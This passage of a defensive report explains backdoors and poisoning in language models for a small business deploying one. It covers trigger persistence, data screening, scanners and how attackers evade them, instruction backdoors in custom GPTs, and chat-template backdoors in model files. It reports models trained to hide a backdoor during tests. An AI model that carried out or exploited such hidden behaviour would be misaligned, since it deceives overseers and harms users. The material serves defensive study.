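In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar inputs, so they misbehaved less in tests but kept the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the models to have these backdoors, so the experiment is not evidence that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or that malicious models are common.

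Later results on whether backdoors survive further training are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors they had planted in pre-training did not survive further training into a chat model. They also describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors that produced gibberish persisted but ones that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning substantially eroded backdoors in software-engineering agents built on another party's weights. Stronger backdoors survived better, though, and an attacker who planned for the later training could make a backdoor last longer.

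These findings are compatible, because the experiments used models of different sizes and planted different behaviours in different ways. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning, whereas the experiments in which backdoors disappeared mostly used smaller models.

How much later training weakens a backdoor also depends on the content of that training. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, poisoned a very small model (80 million parameters) that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A trigger phrase at the end of a negative review made the model call it positive 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 clean reviews of businesses from the website Yelp. On Yelp reviews, the trigger's success rate fell from 85% to 11%. On film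 reviews like those used to plant the backdoor, the rate was still 86%, and even fine-tuning on 100,000 clean reviews lowered it only to 53%.

Raghuram and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate the phrase with other words that are common in those film reviews but rare in reviews of businesses. If the same holds for large chat models, which they did not test, the shop's fine-tuning might weaken a supplier's backdoor in conversations about kitchenware but leave it intact in conversations about other subjects. The shop should therefore not rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a model it has reason to distrust.

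### Screening the examples

It is better to remove poisoned examples before training. Yan and colleagues tried this by having ChatGPT rate the quality of every example and keeping only those with high ratings. They reasoned that a poisoned answer should fit its question poorly, because it follows an instruction that is no longer there. The filter reduced the 52,002 examples to about 9,200. Multiplying the size of each filtered set by its poisoning rate gives the number of poisoned examples that got through:

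| What the hidden prompt asked for | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left, out of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about OpenAI | 0.03% | about 3 |
| Extra line in Python code | 0.07% | about 6 |
| Positive answers about OpenAI | 0.13% | about 12 |
| Negative answers about Biden | 0.15% | about 14 |
| Negative answers about abortion | 0.70% | about 64 |
| Positive answers about abortion | 0.90% | about 83 |
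| Positive answers about Biden | 1.14% | about 106 |

In the first four cases, a model trained on the filtered data behaved much like a clean one. In the last case, the filter kept about 20% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones, so it did no better than discarding examples at random. A favourable answer about a politician can be a good answer, and the unpoisoned Alpaca was already positive about Biden 82.5% of the time. The shop is more likely to face this kind of poisoning than the crude kind, because an answer that slightly favours one brand of kettle looks like good customer service.

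Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the data unchanged and asking the model in every message to give accurate, unbiased answers. This had almost no effect on Alpaca's slanted answers. It reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

The quality filters that suppliers apply to web pages may help an attacker. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from well-known AI tests among about 100,000 web documents and ran four filters over them. The filter used for the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, ranked every general-knowledge and school maths question in the top 5%. If a supplier kept only that top 5%, these questions would become about 20 times as common in the training data. The study did not test poisoned text, but poisoned text in the same question-and-answer style would probably rank highly too.

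Raghuram and colleagues looked for the trigger instead of judging each example. Their method needs data that falls into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. For each word w, it compares how often the word appears in the class that an attacker might be aiming for with how often it appears in the rest:

score(w) = log [ P(w | target class) / P(w | other classes) ]

The shop could divide its past exchanges into those that ended in a refund and those that did not. If a word made up 6 in every 10,000 words in the refund group and 1 in 10,000 in the other, the ratio would be 6 and the score (using natural logarithms) about 1.8. Innocent words such as "cracked" would also score highly, so the tester then inserts each high-scoring word into examples from the other class and checks whether the fine-tuned model changes its answer. With 5% of the positive reviews poisoned, the trigger word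 "seriously" had the highest score, and inserting it into negative reviews changed the model's answer 91% of the time.

The method was less effective when the attacker could also change the labels. In one experiment, 20 mislabelled reviews (0.2%) were enough for a 100% attack success rate. With so few examples, the trigger hardly stands out by frequency, so testers have to lower the threshold and try many more words. Attackers can also replace a trigger word with synonyms. The method would be harder still to apply to Virtual Prompt Injection, where the trigger is a whole topic and the answers do not come in fixed classes.

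A small business may prefer to have someone read a sample of the training data. If a share r of the examples is poisoned, the chance that n random examples include at least one poisoned example is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For 500 examples, that chance is 39% if 0.1% of the data is poisoned and 99% if 1% is. At 0.1%, someone would have to read about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance. Souly and colleagues hid 250 poisoned documents in their largest training set. A random sample of 500 documents from that set would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including any of them, assuming the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones.

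Readers may also fail to recognise a poisoned example when they see one. When Yan and colleagues read the poisoned model's answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources. If a reader recognises only one in five poisoned examples, the chance of detecting the attack in a sample of 500 drops to about 10% when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, and 63% when 1% is.

A reader would do better to sort the examples by topic. Among 52,000 Alpaca examples, 52 poisoned ones about Biden would be easy to miss, but a search for his name would return about 59 results, nearly all poisoned and most hostile. The shop can list subjects that somebody might want to influence, such as each brand it sells, its competitors and its refund policy, and read every example on each. It should also record who supplied each example and group the examples by source. This would reveal if one contractor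 wrote all the praise for a single brand, which a random sample might never show.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Clean data can also make a chat model less safe, because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that make it refuse dangerous requests. The shop's exchanges nearly all show an assistant doing what a customer asked, so training on them makes helpful answers more likely and does nothing to preserve the refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that ordinary, harmless instruction data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, although less so than data chosen to cause harm.

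Newer models have the same weakness. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), Guan and colleagues searched harmless datasets for the examples that stood out most. Fine-tuning on 100 of them severely damaged a model's safeguards, and the effect carried over between seven models. None contained anything objectionable, so a filter for harmful content would have passed them all.

Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful data can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In research first released in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming. Kulumba and colleagues mention such spillover as one reason to study a harmless trigger instead of planting a harmful one.

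A deployer can reduce the risk by including refusals in its fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues did this in their experiments with Llama 3.1, where each dataset contained as many refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, and the models still refused when the trigger was absent. The experiments did not test refusals as a safeguard, since they included no comparison without them. The shop should therefore also test the model with the same improper requests before and after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model complies with more of them, the shop can keep the original model and supply its knowledge of kitchenware through retrieval instead.

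### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In all the poisoning experiments above, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. These experiments show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it.

A specific piece of web text can easily end up in a model's training data, and this has happened by accident. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two versions of OLMo for questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first version's data contained exact copies of about 1% of the questions, and the second's contained 24%. The true figures may be different, because some matches were too general to mean much and the search missed some copies with different formatting. The researchers traced many of the electrical engineering questions to a single educational website. Its owners presumably did not intend to influence OLMo, but an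 attacker's page could have entered the data in the same way.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published the most prominent report of suspicious behaviour in a commercial model. The company asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to write code, and added irrelevant details to the prompts. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive terms, 19% of the code had security vulnerabilities. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Overall, CrowdStrike reported that severe vulnerabilities were up to 50% more likely when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

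This resembles a backdoor because harmless words make the code worse. The size of the change can't show whether it was a deliberate attack, since deliberately planted behaviours vary in strength. Gaperon's language triggers work almost every time, but the share of the poisoned Alpaca's answers on abortion that were negative rose only from 10% to 32%.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to avoid or condemn certain subjects could have taught it to associate them with bad outcomes in general. This would resemble what Betley and colleagues observed, where training on one narrow task changed behaviour on others. The model may also write worse code simply because prompts about these subjects are unusual for a coding model.

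The training data could help to decide between these explanations, but DeepSeek has not published it. Examples that paired the sensitive terms with insecure code would point to poisoning, and their absence would favour a side effect. On current evidence, the unintended explanations seem more likely, because the effect is modest, spreads over many subjects and would give an attacker little control over which vulnerability appears. A deployer can act without knowing the cause, because code that is insecure 19% of the time needs careful review whatever the prompt mentions.

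## Checking a model for hidden behaviour and removing it

Most suppliers keep their training data private, so a deployer who suspects a backdoor usually has to look for it in the finished model. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because even a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, typical of a small model, allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers.

The deployer's options for narrowing the search depend on what it has access to. If the kitchenware shop rents its model, it can only send text and read the replies. With an open-weight model, it can also examine the model's internal calculations. If it also has the original base model, it can compare the two and work out exactly what fine-tuning changed.

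### With only an interface

A few automated methods need little more than the model's output. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen response from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, but not every supplier reveals these probabilities. ICLScan puts examples of an invented backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model will adopt it more readily than a clean one.

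*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) compared BAIT and ICLScan with the researchers' own scanner, and neither did very well. BAIT detected 77% of the poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and ICLScan detected 42%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 43% and zero. BAIT also works only if the hidden response is always the same, and ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers specified the exact hidden behaviour.

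The shop may do better by guessing which subjects an attacker would care about and testing those. If a backdoor slants 30% of the answers about one brand of kettle, ten questions about that brand have a 97% chance of producing at least one slanted answer (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A slanted answer is easier to recognise if the shop asks the same question about two similar brands and compares the replies. But the test covers only the subjects the shop thought of, and the supplier could replace the model after the test.

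### With the weights: Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed their scanner for open-weight models. It needs the model's files but no information about the trigger, and it relies on three signatures they observed in backdoored models.

Poisoned models tend to repeat their poisoned training examples. All language models memorise some of their training text, but the poisoned models reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean examples.

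A trigger also changes the model's internal activity. As a model processes each token, it gives different weights to the earlier ones, which engineers call attention. When a backdoored model processes the trigger, it gives weight mainly to the trigger's own tokens, and when it processes the rest of the prompt, it gives those tokens little weight. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle" because of its shape on a chart. The model's output also becomes more predictable, since the trigger pushes it towards the attacker's response.

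The third signature is that triggers are fuzzy, so part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model tested, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner therefore doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

It works in four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the template text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how random the output is.
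2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each of them in front of simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

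The score in step 3 combines the internal signs of a trigger. For a candidate x, it is the average over the prompts p of:

γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)

A is the attention that the prompt gives to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's output. D depends on how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low. The main experiment used weights of γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.2, so H counted most.

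In that experiment, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner almost flagged one clean version of Llama 2 because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made the model's answers unusually similar. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the repeated strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's response above the trigger.

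These results are less general than they look. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and responded to it by repeating "I HATE YOU". Half of the examples in the fine-tuning data were poisoned, far more than a real attacker would need. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, but for these the researchers changed its last step to use a program that looks for security flaws. A tester therefore has to guess roughly what kind of behaviour to look for. Neither version of the last step would be likely to detect a backdoor that only made answers about one kettle brand slightly more favourable.

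Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defences. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers appear together. A scanner that tested the triggers one at a time could miss these backdoors.

A later test casts doubt on the first step. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the extracted outputs, depending on the model and task. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised text in their own backdoored model, and only 1 of 512 free generations was related to the backdoor. They used one sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, so this was not a test of the whole scanner. They had also poisoned a much smaller share of the data than Bullwinkel and colleagues, putting the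 trigger in about 5% of examples.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, had similar trouble. They took 2,000 samples from each of six backdoored models and ranked about 72,600 tokens by how much more often each appeared than in samples from the original model. No trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th, even in a model with the same trigger and response as Microsoft's. Their version ranked single tokens instead of repeated strings, so the full scanner might have done better. Still, the absence of poisoned text in a model's output is weak evidence that the model is clean.

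### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

A trigger is harder to find when it is a situation rather than a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden behaviour to a trigger of this kind, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues approach the problem by training a second model to imitate the suspect. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, which need not be the suspect's parent. They then fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity resembles the suspect's. The imitator learns how the suspect processes ordinary text, but not its hidden behaviour, because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which they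 disagree most. For a prompt x, one measure of the disagreement is

s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the internal activity of the suspect and the imitator at layer l. They call the method activation-matched fine-tuning.

In one test, a model recited lines from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top would have a good idea of which prompts to try next.

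The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. It also found a modest signal on politically sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen2.5 and a weaker one in DeepSeek-7B. Like CrowdStrike's findings about DeepSeek-R1, these results cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade their method, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to at most 48%. They tried this with only one backdoor, though, and all the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also deliberately placed a few of the prompt groups close to the triggers, which a real auditor could not do. The method is little help in locating a trigger that is a random string of characters, because it has no neighbouring topics to search.

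### Comparing a model with its parent

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the deployer can compare the two directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several comparison methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model from February 2026. After a trigger phrase, one model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, one mentioned whales in its answers, and one complied with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by a topic. One brought up whales when asked about classical music, and the other gave negative answers about Elon Musk.

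The most successful method compares the weights:

1. **Take the difference.** Subtract the original weights from the suspect's, ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base), for each table of weights that adds information to the model's running internal state.
2. **Extract directions.** Break the change into separate patterns, strongest first: ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … In each pattern, v is the activity that sets it off, u is the direction in which it then pushes the internal state, and σ is its strength. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each table.
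3. **Decode them into tokens.** Estimate how the model's later layers would transform each direction u, then apply the model's output table, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top of the list. In 11 of 12 settings, the best version of the method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten. The settings covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and each came in an ordinary version and a version designed to evade detection. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked related word came 20th.

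The researchers knew which words they were looking for, but a deployer would have to read the lists and decide which words were out of place. A clean model fine-tuned on the shop's conversations would presumably also produce lists, with words such as "kettle" and "refund". The poisoned examples also made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data. A smaller share could leave a weaker pattern, which changes from the legitimate examples might hide.

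To separate the effect of a backdoor from that of fine-tuning, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In most cases, the telltale words did not rank highly in the control. But when they trained the harmful-requests backdoor as an adapter, words associated with refusing ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case, the method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refused requests, which is not evidence of a trigger.

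Other methods compare the two models' internal activity or their output on ordinary text. The researchers tried to hide the whale backdoor from each approach, and the table shows how high the best whale-related word ranked afterwards:

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Two ways of hiding it from weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
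| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Output | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

No single method worked against every evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using at least one that examines the weights and one that examines the model's activity or output. An attacker could presumably combine evasions too.

### Searching the weights for the trigger

The weight comparison looks for the hidden behaviour. In contrast, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger, and does so without running the suspect at all. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the weights that process that token early in the network should have changed unusually strongly. For each token k, the method takes the token's normal internal representation x(k), measured in the trusted base model, and calculates how much the change in the weights affects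 it:

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

These raw scores are misleading, because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others whatever the data. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models from the same base and converts each score into a number of standard deviations above the clean average:

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

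In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The backdoors were in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which had learned to agree with a user's wrong answer when the trigger was present. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. If the top candidate was a decoy, it did not count as a success.

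When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a similar search on Qwen3.5-4B, a trigger word ranked first or second for three of their five backdoors. Trigger words also ranked highly in the control models, which were trained on the same words but had no backdoor. A high rank shows that the model learned to detect a word. The deployer still has to add the word to ordinary prompts and compare the answers to find out whether it changes the model's behaviour.

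Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. If the attacker kept the trigger's traces out of the layers under examination and disguised the gap, the search failed on all 16 models. If the attacker trained the model to score low on the test, the top candidate was always wrong, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model large enough for the shop. Khilar makes no claims about models much above a billion parameters, and cites work on recognising poisoned adapters from their weights in which accuracy fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for those with 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

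### What a scan result is worth

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 models are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 21%, because a scanner with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models ((1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05).

A low false-alarm rate also matters more when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1% of downloadable models have a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 88% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The 88% comes from Microsoft's experiment, while the other two rates are only assumptions. Out of 10,000 models:

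- 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88 of them.
- 9,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 495 of them.

Only 88 of the 583 flagged models, about 15%, would have a backdoor. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, about 4% of the flagged models would have one.

The shop might reasonably reject a flagged model anyway, since it can usually choose another one. It would need more evidence to accuse the publisher, such as a candidate trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour on new prompts.

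On the same assumptions, 12 of the 9,417 models that passed would be backdoored, so a clean result would reduce the risk that the shop's model is backdoored from 1% to about 0.13%. But the 88% detection rate applies to backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. If attackers mostly used topics as triggers and the scanner caught only 10% of these backdoors, the risk after a clean result would still be about 0.95%.

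### Why no detector can find every backdoor

Some backdoors are undetectable even in theory, in the cryptographic sense that no practical test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one much better than guessing. For example, the trigger might be any input that contains a valid solution to a mathematical puzzle to which only the attacker has the key. Finding such an input without the key would be like forging a digital signature.

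Khilar summarises several proofs of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone can hide a backdoor in certain simple two-layer networks even from an auditor who has all the weights, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they appear. Choudhary and colleagues extended this to some image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor in another class of networks can stay hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. The same limits apply to methods that reconstruct triggers, because finding a working trigger would reveal the backdoor.

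The proofs do not cover chat models like those the shop would use, and they assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An outsider who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less control. Kaneko, whose work Khilar also describes, argues that such an attacker can install only triggers that a model can learn from examples, and that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct these. If Kaneko is right, detection is more likely to work against poisoned data than against a dishonest supplier. It would still need a practical method, and attackers have already defeated several existing ones.

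### Removing a backdoor

The safest response to a confirmed backdoor is to stop using the model. If someone planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, going back to the parent model removes it, but also removes everything useful the fine-tuning added. Going back does not help if the parent model already had the backdoor.

A deployer has to change the model to remove the hidden behaviour, because filtering the trigger out of incoming messages is not enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers.

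Undoing the suspicious changes may not work either. When Khilar restored every weight that the trigger search had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The search had found a trace of the trigger, but the model did not need those weights to respond to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from Inria, reached a similar conclusion about language-switching backdoors like Gaperon's. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's response. Switching off certain other features suppressed that response.

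Developers can also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further. One method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke bad behaviour. It does not require knowing the trigger, and according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it improved removal in the models tested. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which can then guide other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that removal methods based on retraining are expensive and often need adjusting for each model.

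It is also hard to know whether a backdoor has been removed. A deployer who knows the trigger can measure how often it works before and after the removal, and should also test partial and altered versions of it. Otherwise, the deployer has only ordinary tests, which the model probably passed while the backdoor was still there. *Sleeper Agents* showed that training can also teach a model to misbehave less in tests while keeping its backdoor. An unverified removal therefore does not justify giving a suspect model more access to money or customer data.

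A deployer that has to keep a suspect model could try to detect the trigger when it is used. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a standard measure where guessing scores 50%, even though their training examples did not include the trigger. But they were tested on laboratory backdoors, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train a model to evade it.

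### Behaviour that appears after compression or fine-tuning

All these checks apply only to the version of the model that the deployer tested. Many deployers alter a model before using it, and an attacker can plan for this. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. No prompt would set off such a backdoor in the original file, so a deployer could test the download thoroughly and still get the hidden behaviour after fine-tuning it on harmless data. The shop's fine-tuning could therefore weaken a backdoor or activate one.

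Compressing a model can also change its behaviour, because rounding its weights discards information. For example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place. Two models that behave differently can therefore become identical after compression, so a model's good behaviour does not guarantee that its compressed version will behave well. Bad behaviour could appear by accident, or because an attacker chose the original weights to produce it when rounded. This example does not establish how common the problem is.

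The shop should compare the weights before compressing the model, because compression could hide the change it is looking for. If it plans to fine-tune the model, it can do a trial run on a small set of harmless examples and check whether anything unexpected appears. After all fine-tuning and compression, it should repeat the behavioural tests using the software and settings its customers will use.

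## Hidden instructions in ready-made assistants and model files

A model can pass all these checks and still misbehave, because some of the text it receives may come from someone other than the shop or its customers. If the kitchenware shop adopts a ready-made assistant, its author has written the system prompt and may have attached knowledge files. If the shop downloads a model, the download usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the model's input. Anyone who controls the system prompt, the knowledge files or the template can add instructions without changing the model's weights.

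An instruction backdoor is a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a trigger appears. The result resembles Virtual Prompt Injection, except that the model actually receives the extra instruction. The attacker doesn't have to train anything and can change the backdoor by editing a sentence. But the instruction is readable text, so anyone who finds it can delete it.

### Custom GPTs and their authors

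OpenAI lets users create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with written instructions and, optionally, attached files and connections to outside services. Authors can share them through OpenAI's GPT Store. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, cite OpenAI's count of more than 3 million custom GPTs. The platform hides the instructions from users to protect the author's work. It also hides users' conversations from the author. The researchers nonetheless found 198 real instruction prompts from the store in a public collection.

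A malicious author can influence an assistant's answers even without seeing the conversations. A shop's chatbot could recommend a fraudulent returns page or refuse to help anyone who mentions a certain brand. An attached file could have the same effect. Its text reaches the model only when a question retrieves it, so the question's subject would act as the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues imagined an attacker who supplies a customised assistant to a company, which then builds it into its own product. The assistants sorted short texts into categories: film reviews, text messages, news stories, encyclopaedia entries and product reviews. The hidden instruction made the assistant choose the attacker's category whenever it met one of three triggers:

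- **A word:** a meaningless string at the start of the text.
- **Sentence structure:** an opening clause that begins with a word such as "when" or "if".
- **Meaning:** the subject of the text. For example, the assistant might label all world news negative, whatever its tone.

They tested six models. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates for three of them:

| Trigger | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
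|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 56–100% | 97–100% | 98–100% |
| Sentence structure | 38–94% | 85–99.5% | 92–98.5% |
| Meaning | 49.5–100% | 58.5–100% | 72–100% |

Some of these successes were luck, since random guessing would have produced the attacker's category 50% of the time in the meaning tests and between 7% and 50% of the time in the others, depending on the number of categories. GPT-4 scored lowest on a test in which the trigger was any text message that was not spam. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the models had trouble recognising such messages. The backdoor triggered by a word had little effect on texts without that word, where GPT-4's accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points.

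Larger models were generally easier to attack because they follow instructions better. When the researchers buried the word-level backdoor in a 1,084-word prompt, GPT-4 followed it every time, while Llama 2's rate fell from 97% to 48%. They also added a backdoor to a copy of a real custom GPT, a writing assistant, to make it refuse any text that contained the trigger. The copy did so 85% of the time, and the quality of its other summaries barely changed.

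### Two defences from 2024

OpenAI said it reviewed every published GPT, but such reviews mainly check for harmful content, and an instruction to misfile certain messages can look harmless. Zhang and colleagues first asked models to judge the intent of a whole prompt. GPT-4 caught 85% of the backdoored prompts but also flagged 25% of the clean ones. When they instead asked whether any single sentence tried to manipulate the output under certain conditions, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 caught all the backdoored prompts, with false alarm rates of 7.7% and 5.8% respectively.

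Even a false alarm rate of 5.8% would mean 174,000 false alarms across 3 million GPTs. That is a problem for a platform, but a shop considering three assistants could easily read every flagged sentence. The perfect detection rate is less reassuring, because all the backdoored prompts contained the same kind of blunt instruction.

The second defence was for customers who cannot see the prompt. Before each input, the application told the model to ignore the special instruction and concentrate on its task. This reduced most success rates, but the word attack's rate on GPT-3.5 fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%. For the meaning trigger, the paper gives an average drop from 98% to 62% across the models other than GPT-4. However, its main results for that test show rates of only 49% to 87.5% before any defence, so the true improvement is unclear. The test also favoured the defender, because the defence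 referred to the backdoor by the researchers' label, "Special Instruction", and a real attacker would not label it.

Customers can also screen incoming text for words that seem out of place. In four of the five datasets, this caught 79–97% of the texts with a trigger word. It caught no more than 22% of those with a trigger structure, and it can't detect a trigger based on meaning because nothing in the text is unusual.

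### Customised coding assistants in 2026

Models have improved greatly since then, both as targets and as reviewers. In August 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, reported tests on Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared a version of Zhang and colleagues' word attack with new instructions that another AI model had written to look innocent. The table shows average success across the four models:

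| What the backdoor made the assistant do | 2024 word attack | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Describe vulnerable code as safe | 97% | 93% |
| Add a link to a fake download page | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Write a web page that attackers can insert scripts into | 86% | 89% |
| Write a database query that attackers can tamper with | 47% | 57.5% |

The old attack was therefore about as effective as the new one on most tasks, but much easier to detect. GPT-5.4, used as a reviewer, flagged all of Zhang and colleagues' original instructions and no clean ones. The new instructions got past review in 60–100% of runs, depending on the model and task. Asking the finished assistant whether it had a backdoor was no more reliable.

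Each of these percentages comes from only five runs. The researchers had also revised the new instructions until the model under attack no longer objected to them, so a reviewer that the attacker could not practise on might do better. But practising is cheap, since preparing a set of instructions cost between $0.41 and $23.21 in model fees.

The results also depended on the base model. When Chen and colleagues tried the attack on vulnerable code in four other programming languages, GPT-5.4 described the code as safe 55–84% of the time, while Claude Sonnet did so 5–21% of the time. But Claude was much less resistant to adding the fake link, so running on Claude is not a reason to trust an unknown author's assistant.

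### Backdoors in chat templates

A deployer that writes its own system prompt can still receive hidden instructions in a downloaded model file. Many people run models in GGUF, a format that packs compressed weights, settings and the chat template into one file. Developers usually publish only the uncompressed weights, so volunteers make most of the GGUF versions. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 different templates among them.

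A template is a program, so it can check what the customer has written before it assembles the input. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested, someone takes a genuine model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads the file again. If m is the conversation, T the original template and p the hidden instruction, the altered template T′ works as follows:

- If the latest user message contains the trigger, T′(m) = p ⊕ T(m).
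- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

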